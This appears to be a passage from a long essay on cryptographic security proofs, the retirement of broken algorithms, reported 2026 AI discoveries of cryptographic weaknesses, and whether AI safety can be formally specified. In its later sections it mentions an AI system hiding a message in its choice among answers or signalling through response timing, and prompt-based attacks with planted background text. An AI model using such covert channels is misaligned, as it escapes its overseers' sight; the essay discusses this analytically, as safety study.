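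A scheme that is proven secure for a single user can be easier to break when many people use it. Suppose every user has a different 128-bit key, but all of their messages begin with the same greeting. An attacker can encrypt the greeting under a guessed key and check the result against everyone's messages at once. With 2³⁰ users, about a billion, the attacker should find someone's key after roughly 2⁹⁸ guesses, instead of 2¹²⁸ with a single user. Koblitz and Menezes describe several schemes that have single-user proofs but can be attacked n times faster when there are n users.

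The losses multiply. With L = 2⁴⁰ and a billion (about 2³⁰) users, the bound is 2⁴⁰ × 2³⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁸, and the computers in the earlier example could run 2⁵⁸ steps in less than a second. The proof therefore no longer rules out an attack that fast, even if nobody knows of one.

### What defenders of proofs reply

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the critics' claims "utterly wrong". He mainly argues that a designer's intuition works well enough when the designer knows the conditions in which a system will run. In cryptography, an adversary chooses those conditions after the design is finished and looks for ones the designer never imagined, so the designer's intuition matters much less than the attacker's. Goldreich concludes that rigorous analysis, which is useful in most sciences, is indispensable in cryptography.

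Although security proofs need assumptions, Goldreich argues that a proof is still better than just assuming the scheme is secure, because simple assumptions are easier to judge. The example is zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Most people doubt, when they first hear of them, that they can exist for hard problems. But their existence follows from the much more familiar assumption that some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse. A reduction lets people judge an assumption they understand fairly well instead of a scheme they don't understand.

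Goldreich blames most of the failures on bad definitions. Some texts once called encryption secure if nobody could work out the key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted provably meets that definition. This is a good defence of proof as a method, but it is less reassuring to people who bought a Bluetooth device, because they can't tell whether the experts have found the right definition yet.

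*A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* (Damgård, 2007) defends reductions with large losses. Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older RSA encryption standard, which had no proof, by studying a server's error messages, without making any progress on RSA itself. Damgård argues that any reduction to the RSA problem, however loose, would have ruled this out, because the attack would have had to solve that problem. Such a proof does not help in choosing key sizes, but it does show that the design cannot be broken without solving the hard problem.

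A security proof holds only for attackers that its model covers. In 2001, James Manger attacked RSA-OAEP, a padding method with a security proof, by exploiting the timing and wording of its error messages. The proof still helped, because it limited attackers to what a particular implementation leaked.

The critics accept much of this. Koblitz and Menezes agree with the cryptographer Jonathan Katz that it would be "snobbery at its purest" to reject these proofs for falling short of pure mathematics. They also concede that proofs force designers to be precise, and that proofs rule out whole classes of attack, so testers can concentrate on other attacks and on the assumptions. They even trust the random oracle, a popular idealisation that treats a hash function as if it gave a truly random answer to every new question, more than Goldreich does. They know of no realistic scheme that has failed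 because of it. Goldreich accepts it as a sanity check but thinks it has done more harm than good, because people mistake it for real security.

Cryptographers still disagree about what to do when a proof and engineering experience conflict. Koblitz and Menezes want designers to keep extra checks as a safety margin even if the proof doesn't need them. The HMQV example supports them, and so does the lottery example, where putting Alice's public key inside the signed message would have stopped Bob. Damgård defends the ingredients that designers add only to make a proof work, because one of them may block an attack nobody has thought of. A cautious designer can follow both pieces of advice, but the resulting system will be somewhat slower.

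The history doesn't show how much proofs reduce the rate of failure. Goldreich says that schemes built on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis, but gives no count. Koblitz and Menezes count dozens of flawed proofs without saying how many sound ones there are, or how unproven schemes of the same age have fared.

### What a proof checker would have caught

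A computer checking every step would have rejected OCB2's security proof. To apply the theorem about the component, the designer would have had to prove that nobody could make both versions run with the same mask, and no such proof exists. A checker should also have exposed the errors behind HMQV and the routers' signatures.

Until recently, machine-checked proofs took more expert time than most cryptographers could spare. One for the quantum-resistant standard ML-KEM took more than ten experts one or two years. In *ShannonProver*, a human expert writes the description of the scheme, the security definitions and the assumptions. One AI agent then divides the theorem into smaller lemmas, and other agents try to prove them. If a lemma looks hopeless, they report back and the first agent divides the work differently. The system took two hours to prove a theorem about MEE-CBC, the kind of encryption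 that caused serious security problems in TLS. The original proof took experts a few weeks.

In 2019 Koblitz and Menezes doubted whether automated proof tools would save human effort. They had some reason to, because Koblitz had examined a much-praised automatic proof for full domain hash and found that its 14,800 lines of code formalised only a rough argument. AI has since reduced the human effort these tools require.

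Their other doubt still stands, because many of the failures began in the human expert's part of the work. A checker would have accepted Lindell's theorem, which is true of points without coordinates. It would also accept the proof for the signature scheme that let Bob claim Alice's prize. A proof about MEE-CBC does not cover timing unless somebody writes timing into the definition.

Something similar happened with TLS 1.3, which several teams had analysed carefully, some with automatic tools. In March 2019 Drucker and Gueron found an attack on the option that lets two computers connect using a secret they already share. If a computer uses the same secret both to make and to accept connections, an attacker can send that computer's messages back to it, making it connect to itself while its log records a connection to the other computer. Drucker and Gueron identified the gap in two earlier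 analyses, one automatic and one by hand, and warned that automatic proofs may be incomplete if the model leaves out an assumption.

### Certificates for AI models

Cryptographers have begun to prove things about AI models too, and Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found a familiar gap between theory and practice. Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide claims and wants to keep it secret, but an auditor wants to know that it is accurate. The insurer can publish a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gets at least 99% of the auditor's test cases right. Later it can prove to each customer that it used the same model.

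Even if all of this cryptography works perfectly, customers can still be misled, because the theorem covers only the auditor's test cases and customers bring new ones. If the insurer sees the test cases before it seals the envelope, it can prepare its training data so that the model does well on those cases and badly on others. Luck and colleagues built a model that scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh cases of the same kind. They got similar results with certificates of fairness and of privacy in training, and simple statistical checks on the training data did not reveal the manipulation. They judged six of nine published certification schemes to be at least partly vulnerable, some because their designers had proposed using public test data.

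Luck and colleagues changed the definition, and don't claim to have found errors in the cryptography of these schemes. Under their definition, a model may pass only if it has the property, within a small error, across the whole population from which the test cases are drawn. They then proved that a general design for audits meets this definition. The design mainly requires test cases that are independent of the model and its training data, which an auditor can arrange by drawing new ones after the insurer has sealed the envelope. A model that is right 30% of the time would have about a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of getting at least 99 of 100 fresh cases right.

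Auditors therefore need a steady supply of new test cases, since a set the insurer has already seen no longer offers this protection. The repaired guarantee also applies only to cases that arrive at random from the same population. It doesn't cover a fraudster who studies the insurer's decisions and words a claim so the model will approve it.

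## Whether cryptography retires algorithms before attackers break them

When someone finds a fast way to solve the hard problem behind a scheme, the scheme's security proof no longer protects its users, and they must switch to another algorithm. The mixed position assumes that users can plan the switch and finish it before attacks begin. Cryptographers have retired enough algorithms since the 1970s to test that assumption, and they have often been late.

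### Fifty years of retirements

DES encrypts data. MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short fingerprint. If somebody finds a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. RSA can encrypt or sign, and it gets stronger as the number an attacker must factor gets longer.

| Algorithm | Published or standardised | First serious weakness | First practical break | Official end | From break to end |
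|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1977: Diffie and Hellman estimate that a $20 million machine could find a key in a day | 1997: volunteers find a key by trial and error | 2005: NIST withdraws the standard | 8 years |
| MD5 | 1992 | 1996: Dobbertin finds a collision in its core component | 2004: Wang and colleagues find full collisions | 2011: the internet's standards body rules it out for signatures | 7 years |
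| SHA-1, new signatures | 1995 | 2005: Wang, Yin and Yu find a shortcut to collisions | 2017: researchers at CWI and Google produce a collision | End of 2013: NIST disallows it | Ended 3 years before the break |
| SHA-1, remaining uses | 1995 | 2005: the same shortcut | 2017: the same collision | End of 2030: date set by NIST | 13 years |
| RSA, 512 bits | 1978 | 1994: volunteers factor a 426-bit number | 1999: researchers factor a 512-bit number | 2012: Windows starts blocking keys under 1,024 bits | 13 years |
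| RSA, 1,024 bits | 1978 | 2003: Shamir and Tromer design a factoring machine | None published before its end | End of 2013: NIST disallows new signatures | Ended first |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 1978 | 1994: Shor shows that a quantum computer could factor quickly | None published | After 2035, on NIST's October 2026 schedule | Not yet known |

People saw from the start that DES keys were too short. They have 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. Diffie and Hellman imagined a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, which would try them all in 20 hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. The machine would have needed nine days to try every key, but it found the right one in 56 hours. NIST took another seven years to withdraw the standard.

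SHA-1 was barely retired before it was broken. NIST stopped federal agencies from making new SHA-1 signatures at the end of 2013, but browsers kept accepting them from websites. Google's Chrome stopped in January 2017, and researchers published the first collision about a month later. They used a shortcut that had been known for 12 years, and it took them roughly nine quintillion SHA-1 calculations, about 100,000 times fewer than a search without the shortcut would need.

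NIST retired 1,024-bit RSA more promptly, partly because factoring had improved at a fairly steady pace. Researchers publicly factored a number of 426 bits in 1994, 512 bits in 1999, 768 bits in 2009 and 829 bits in 2020, a gain of about 15 or 16 bits a year. At that pace, 1,024-bit numbers would first be factored in the early 2030s and 2,048-bit numbers near the end of the century. But a forecast like this holds only as long as nobody finds a much better method.

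### What MD5's late retirement cost

MD5 was never a NIST standard, so no agency had the power to withdraw it. The consequences were worst for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A company called a certificate authority signs the fingerprint of each certificate.

In 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues used MD5 collisions to turn themselves into a certificate authority. They prepared one certificate for an ordinary website and another that would let its holder sign certificates for any site in the world. With about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles, they calculated filler that gave both certificates the same MD5 fingerprint. Then they asked a real authority to sign the ordinary one and copied the signature onto the other. Browsers accepted the forgery, because the signature really was valid for that fingerprint. (The researchers gave it an expiry date in 2004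 so that nobody could misuse it.)

They also had to guess the serial number and time that the authority would add before signing, so they chose an authority that numbered its certificates in order and took six seconds to issue each one. Random serial numbers make this guessing hopeless, and authorities could introduce them much faster than they could abandon MD5. Patching worked well here, but only at authorities that knew they had a problem.

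In 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate to pass the program off as a Windows update. They could do this because Microsoft had overlooked a licensing service that still signed certificates with MD5, eight years after Wang's collisions. Stevens examined the forgery and found that it used a collision method nobody had published. Flame's makers evidently had cryptanalysts of their own, so attackers could do more than the public record of attacks showed.

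### Why replacement takes so long

A new algorithm usually takes 10 to 20 years to go from a published standard to full use, according to *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), the first draft of NIST's plan for replacing RSA and elliptic curves. Before a bank can use post-quantum (quantum-resistant) algorithms, standards bodies must change the protocols that carry its traffic, programmers must update the software libraries, manufacturers must redesign the chips that store its keys, and certificate authorities must be able to sign with the new algorithms.

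Some of these changes are awkward because the new algorithms need more space. A common elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, while a signature from the middle version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes up 3,309. A protocol or chip designed for 64-byte signatures may not have room for the larger ones.

Embedded devices are the hardest case. A pump controller might check the manufacturer's signature before it installs an update, using code and a public key stored in permanent memory. If attackers learn to forge that signature, they can install whatever they like, and the manufacturer can't send out a new signature check. In its advice of December 2026, the NSA warns that such components may be "difficult or impossible to update" after purchase, so somebody who buys a pump with a 20-year life is also choosing its signature algorithm for 20 years.

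The need for compatibility delays even people who could switch immediately. In late 2015, as browsers prepared to drop SHA-1, Facebook estimated that 3–7% of browsers in use could not handle its successor. Their users, mostly people with old phones in poorer countries, would have lost access to secure websites. But keeping an old option can also create security risks. In the 1990s, American export rules forced software makers to offer 512-bit RSA to foreign customers. In 2015, researchers found that more than a third of secure websites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted those keys, which left some browsers open to downgrade attacks.

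A broken algorithm keeps working, so the people responsible also get no reminder that they are late in replacing it. Replacing it may cause an outage, for which the administrator will be blamed, but leaving it alone will probably bring no complaints until someone uncovers a program like Flame.

### NIST's schedule for RSA

In its 2024 draft IR 8547, NIST tried to deal with these delays by announcing dates far in advance. It proposed to deprecate RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Federal agencies could keep using longer RSA keys and stronger elliptic curves until 2035, with no earlier deprecation.

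NIST approved the final version of the plan, Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), on 21 October 2026 and published it six days later. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. Including every size makes sense as a defence against quantum computers, because longer keys give much less protection against Shor's method than against ordinary factoring. NIST still plans to disallow these algorithms after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

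Some federal systems have to move sooner. A presidential order of June 2026 requires agencies to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The Department of Commerce must also complete a pilot migration by the end of 2027 (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*). Classified systems follow a separate NSA timetable with a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

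NIST's new schedule lasted about five weeks. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that on 3 December NIST announced it was reassessing how long the old algorithms would remain adequate and would soon issue a more aggressive timeline. Discoveries by AI companies prompted the reassessment.

### Messages that outlast their encryption

An organisation can finish its migration before anyone breaks the old algorithm and still lose its secrets, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once someone finds a way to decrypt them. Moody and colleagues call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA believes that adversaries are already doing it.

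The mathematician Michele Mosca summed up the problem in an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration will take, and z the number of years until attackers can break the old algorithm. An organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its patients' records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects its current encryption to be broken in 12. It will finish migrating four years before the break, but records encrypted with the old method in year 8 must stay secret until year 18 (8 + 10), six years after the break.

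If the hospital starts in 2027, it will send its last record under the old encryption in 2035. That record should stay secret until 2045, but anyone who has stored a copy can read it from 2039. Records sent before 2029 are safe because their ten years of secrecy end before the break, but those sent from 2029 to 2035 are at risk. To protect them all, the hospital would have to finish in z − x = 2 years rather than 8.

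If AI brings the break forward from 2039 to 2033, z falls to 6. Then x alone is greater than z, and the hospital could not protect its records even if it migrated overnight. Records it sent as far back as 2023 would still need to be secret when the break came. Migrating quickly would limit further losses, but it would not protect copies that an attacker already has.

Signatures are less exposed to this. Someone who learns to forge a signature in 2039 can't go back to 2035 and log into the hospital's computers, so x is usually zero and the hospital's 8 years would be soon enough. This fits the presidential order, which sets an earlier date for key exchange than for signatures. The exception is equipment like the pump controller, whose working life counts towards y.

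Browsers and network companies have followed the same order and moved faster than the government requires. Chrome began using a post-quantum hybrid for key exchange by default in 2024. Earlier in 2026, Google and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, each set a 2029 target for completing their migrations, including signatures. That is six years before NIST's last date.

### Breaks that came without warning

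The inequality is useful only if someone can estimate z. Any estimate made in early July 2022 for SIKE, a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, would have proved badly wrong by the end of the month.

In SIKE, two computers agree on a key by each taking a secret walk through an enormous network of elliptic curves. Each announces the curve where its walk ended and, so that the other can complete the calculation, where the walk sends certain points. Cryptographers had studied this idea since 2011, and on 5 July 2022 NIST chose SIKE for a further round of evaluation. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that used those extra points and a theorem from 1997 to reconstruct the secret walk. The attack took about an hour on one core of an ordinary computer to recover a key from a version of SIKE that its designers had meant to be as hard to break as AES-128.

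Nobody has solved the general problem of finding a walk between two curves, but SIKE revealed more information to attackers than that problem does. Its designers soon accepted that it was insecure. Few users had adopted it, so the damage to them was small. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an established elliptic-curve method, so those connections did not depend on SIKE alone. Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had used a laptop to break Rainbow in a weekend. Rainbow was a signature scheme that had reached the last round of the same competition.

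People found those attacks, but in July 2026 a model from Anthropic found one that weakened HAWK, a candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, whereas DES was withdrawn eight years after its first practical break. HAWK was much easier to withdraw because it was still on trial, while banks and governments had built DES into their systems.

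Researchers have also recently improved an attack on AES-128, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, but only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. A seven-round attack from 2013 required the victim to encrypt about 2⁹⁷ blocks of data chosen by the attacker, which would take 5,000 years at a billion billion blocks a second. The best-known attack on all ten rounds, from 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key. The new result does not threaten data encrypted with full AES-128, but cryptographers track attacks on reduced versions to see how much safety margin remains.

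Google DeepMind announced in early November 2026 that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. The work matters to anyone who still relies on 1,024-bit keys but does not threaten 2,048-bit keys. On NIST's usual estimates, 1,024-bit RSA offers about 80 bits of security and 2,048-bit RSA about 112, so the longer keys are about four billion (2³²) times harder to break. NIST had disallowed new signatures with 1,024-bit keys almost 13 years earlier, so agencies that followed its schedule were not at risk from DeepMind's discovery. This is the best recent evidence for planned retirement.

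### The December 2026 disclosures

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms. Its new reason, in addition to quantum computers, was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices judged in a joint statement that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Within hours, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call for faster migration, according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*.

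Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, not in programming mistakes that someone could patch. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also considered the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

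The companies and agencies have withheld the names of the affected algorithms, the methods, how much computing an attack would need and the exact dates of discovery. Soghoian collects several guesses by outsiders, which mostly point to elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a very widely used curve, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use this word more loosely than other people. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred something similar from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. None of this is official. The guidance tells operators of national security systems to remove several unapproved algorithms but does not describe them as broken, and it suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems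 that can't yet move, according to Matishak and Martin.

Anthropic had added to the confusion with another announcement on 30 November, when it published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards that everyone was being urged to adopt. An AI model had found a theoretical quantum attack on them. TechSpot explains that the attack beats existing methods only for keys much longer than those in use, and is considerably slower at today's sizes. Anthropic still recommends both standards, but the research lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of this kind. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice work.

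The official statements were hard to interpret, even for specialists. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The two companies later confirmed that their models had found real weaknesses. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures and has no central operator who could order its owners to migrate.

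Secrecy gives defenders time, since an attacker who doesn't know the method has to rediscover it. But a hospital that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can't decide which of its systems to replace first, and nobody outside a small group can estimate z. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will attempt something like the preparations for the year 2000 without the years of planning and testing, and bring down important systems in the process. The announcement also helps attackers a little, because they now know there is something to find.

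The companies' actions are more informative than their reassurances. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to migrate their own systems several years from now, but they have moved the date to the first half of 2027, and their most critical systems will finish earlier. Companies don't usually compress years of engineering into months for a purely theoretical problem. They may be worried about stored messages, or about how soon others will find the same weaknesses. The companies note that "American labs are not the only research labs", and two of them made such discoveries independently, which suggests that a third could too.

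### What made retirement possible

In December 2026, people at least had replacement algorithms to switch to. To prepare for quantum computers, NIST had asked for post-quantum algorithms in 2016, accepted 69 candidates for its first round, and published three standards in August 2024. The new algorithms also avoid the weaknesses that AI models found. That is partly luck, but it was possible because cryptographers had prepared replacements while the old algorithms still seemed sound. They had also prepared early for previous transitions. AES was ready four years before NIST withdrew DES, and SHA-1's successors were available before anyone found the shortcut to collisions.

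The competition also gave researchers a reason to attack candidates before people depended on them, and SIKE, Rainbow and HAWK all failed at that stage. Surviving such attacks is weaker evidence of security now that an AI model can find in days what years of human study had missed, and new candidates will have to face AI attackers as well. NIST's replacements don't all rely on lattices. One of its three standards uses hash functions, and in 2025 NIST also selected HQC, which uses error-correcting codes. If the lattice research leads to a practical attack, users will have alternatives.

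The record gives limited support to the case for proofs. The companies place the new weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which a security reduction assumes is sound. But reductions help engineers retire algorithms, because they show which schemes depend on which problem. If a problem turns out to be easy, engineers can list the schemes that no longer have a guarantee, without waiting for an attack on each one.

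Patches have mostly given people more time to replace vulnerable algorithms. Random serial numbers protected certificates while authorities moved away from MD5, and longer RSA keys may do the same for systems that can't yet move to post-quantum algorithms. The extra time helped when people used it to make the replacement, but it also made the replacement easier to postpone.

Planned retirement is the best approach if a tested successor exists and there is enough warning to install it, but AI is shortening that warning. NIST consulted for years before setting its dates for RSA, and the dates needed revision after five weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI can respond in months because they control their own software, but the owner of a pump controller can't. For equipment like that, designing it to be replaceable from the start is much more useful than setting a retirement date.

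AI developers have no equivalent of the 2024 standards, which experts had spent years attacking and which rely on different principles from the algorithms they replace. If a method that AI developers depend on fails suddenly, they will be roughly where cryptographers would have been if AI had found these weaknesses in 2016.

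## Whether safe behaviour and its effects on the world can be written down precisely

NIST could hold a competition for new signature schemes because cryptographers already agreed on what a secure signature is. The organisers of a similar competition for alignment methods would first have to define what counts as winning. Supporters of proofs need that definition before they can start, and developers who rely on patches need enough of it to know what to repair.

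### Secrecy as a game

*Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial on electronic voting, explains how cryptographers define secrecy as a game between a referee and an attacker. The referee generates the keys and publishes the public one. The attacker picks two messages of the same length. The referee tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and gives the result to the attacker, who has to say which message it contains. Random guessing wins half the time, and the scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better.

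Rabin's scheme fails this test. Suppose n = 77 and the attacker picks the messages 10 and 13. Because n is public, anyone can square them modulo 77 to get 23 and 15. If the referee hands over 23, the attacker knows the message was 10. The attacker wins every time without factoring n, although Rabin's theorem is still true. To pass, a public-key scheme has to mix a fresh random number into each encryption, so that the same message looks different every time.

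A tougher version of the game lets the attacker ask for decryptions of anything except the ciphertext in question, since decrypting that would give away the answer. The rules are exact enough for a program to referee, so nobody has to judge whether the attacker succeeded. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can break cryptographic algorithms, an agent plays the attacker while a program in a separate container picks the keys, tracks the game and answers the requests the rules allow.

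Even secrecy takes some care to define. A voting system that revealed nothing about anyone's vote could never announce a unanimous result, because that shows how everyone voted. Keeler and Smyth describe a weaker requirement, that an attacker can't distinguish an election from one in which the same votes came from different voters.

### The same game for an AI system

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar game for AI. A developer trains a model, and in one version the attacker examines the finished model before choosing a prompt and accompanying background text, such as emails for the model to read. The attacker wins unless the model's answer is correct, useful and harmless. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when nobody is attacking it, and an attacker can raise this to 30%. The attacker's advantage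 is the difference, 28 percentage points. In a secure system it would be close to zero.

A program can check whether a guess matches a coin toss, but Villa and colleagues write that the test for whether an answer is "correct, useful, and harmless" is not implementable. If a user asks which meeting is next, "the one which follows your current meeting" is correct but useless. People also disagree about what is harmless, and in their framework this depends on the developer's objectives. If a company trains its chatbot to claim that elephants can fly, the claim meets those objectives.

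The game is still useful for parts of the problem. Villa and colleagues prove that a designer can split the test into separate conditions, with one AI system proposing answers and another rejecting those that break a condition. If each system is secure for its own condition, the combination is secure for both. A condition such as "the answer contains no password from this list" could then have an exact test, even if there is never an exact test for usefulness.

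*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) defines helpfulness and harm precisely using games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In one game, a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for treasure. If only one of them picks the right place, that player keeps it all. Otherwise they split it equally. Without advice, each can expect half. If an AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender's expected share rises to three-quarters. If the attacker hears the advice too, each player's expected share is half again.

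Mattsson and colleagues chose such games because helpfulness and harm are harder to define outside them. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they claimed that they expected a coworker to do this to them, it listed tactics to watch for. A bully could use the same list, and nobody has a table of payoffs that would show whether giving it was helpful or harmful.

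### Objections to modelling the world

A proof about an AI system's effects also needs a world model, as in Guaranteed Safe AI. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark makes the especially bold claim that such proofs should make harm impossible "according to the laws of physics".

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, and that biology and society have no complete set of rules to turn into symbols. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program would follow its design and nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

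Dickson thinks that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A chatbot's answer may be even harder to model, because nobody knows who will read or repost it.

Even a perfect model would need a starting state, and Dickson doubts that anyone could measure one well enough. Researchers at Google who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

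Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, likes formal verification but thinks some of its advocates promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that even with a world model and a specification, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and that the time might be better spent working out what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving the products of DNA synthesisers safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

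### Ammann's replies

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but argues that a useful one doesn't have to. The model should be a sound over-approximation, which means it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that can't.

For example, suppose a vaccine store must not get warmer than 8°C. Its thermometer shows only that the temperature is between 3 and 5°C, but engineers have established that the store warms by at most 1°C an hour if the cooling fails. They can therefore conclude that if the cooling fails now, the store will stay within the limit for at least three hours, without knowing the exact temperature or the position of every box.

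This answers Dickson's point about starting conditions well, because a range can be enough. Its weakness is that somebody has to justify the figure of 1 degree an hour. Engineers can measure how fast a cold store warms, but nobody has a comparable limit on how far a clever speaker can change a listener's mind.

Dickson contrasts proofs of a zero failure rate with the rough estimates engineers already have. Ammann replies that people can also prove an upper limit on the probability of failure, for instance that the store has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 8 degrees during a shift. Unlike an estimate, this limit can't be too low unless the model is wrong. But as Dickson notes, even 1% is much less interesting than a real guarantee when the failure is a machine printing a dangerous pathogen.

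Critics also expect guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann thinks this may be enough if a simpler backup controller is ready to take over, because the verifier then only has to show that the backup could still recover the situation a couple of steps later. This approach suits a car or a power station, but it doesn't help when an AI system publishes something dangerous, because the backup can't make people forget what they have read.

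Ammann would specify the states that a system must never enter, instead of everything people want from it. Anyone could inspect the specification, and AI could help find gaps in it by suggesting surprising cases it allows.

Ammann also limits the method to subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The method isn't promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications could together protect much of the infrastructure that a hostile person or AI system might attack.

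Ammann wants Guaranteed Safe AI to handle systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, so a reader of the post asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Nobody in the discussion had a convincing one. Ammann's nearest answer is to ask the AI system only questions that provably have a single correct answer. If asked for the prime factors of 77, the system can reply "7 and 11" or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information, whereas a choice among 1,024 acceptable answers could carry a hidden ten-bit message.

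Another reader suggested assuming that people are safe from any manipulative message below a certain number of bits. But nobody knows that number, and an AI system might also send information through the time it takes to answer. The restriction would also make the system less useful, because most useful work, such as writing a report or designing a bridge, has no single correct answer.

In a reply to Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole programme "vaporware", complaining that its advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss whether it is feasible, and about powerful AI when they discuss why it matters. This complaint has held up fairly well, since Ammann's own programme at ARIA has turned to verifying software. Hatfield-Dodds also wrote that developers who really had a guarantee would have no reason to plan to monitor the running system. That is less persuasive,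 since the car in the rain still needed its monitor despite having a guarantee.

### From listed sequences to pathogens

A DNA synthesiser takes a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T and makes the corresponding molecule. The rule "Never make a sequence on this list" is exact, because a program can check it just by comparing letters. Engineers could try to prove that the machine always runs this check before making a molecule.

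But a list of exact sequences is too narrow. Cells read the DNA for a protein three letters at a time, and most of a protein's building blocks have more than one three-letter spelling. TTAAGCCGT and CTGTCTAGA differ in seven of their nine letters, yet a cell makes the same three building blocks from both. The rule should cover every sequence that produces a listed protein. This is still exact, because biologists have a complete table of the spellings, but no similar table shows which slightly altered proteins are still dangerous.

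Omohundro suggested a stricter rule in the comments on Ammann's post. The machine would print only sequences that a biosafety board had approved, so it would also refuse dangerous sequences that nobody had thought of. This rule can also be written precisely, but a laboratory would have to wait for the board's approval before printing anything new, such as part of a vaccine. A proof would show that the machine obeyed the board, but the board could still be wrong. This is a much weaker guarantee than the one Tegmark and Omohundro wanted in *Provably safe systems*, which was proof that designs were safe for humans.

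Ammann aims for something in between, a way to guarantee that a virus can't infect people. Ammann agrees that predicting how often one patient will cough would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. To rule out infection, however, researchers would "just" have to model whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, that would be 50,000 pairs, each modelled on a tiny patch of cell membrane.

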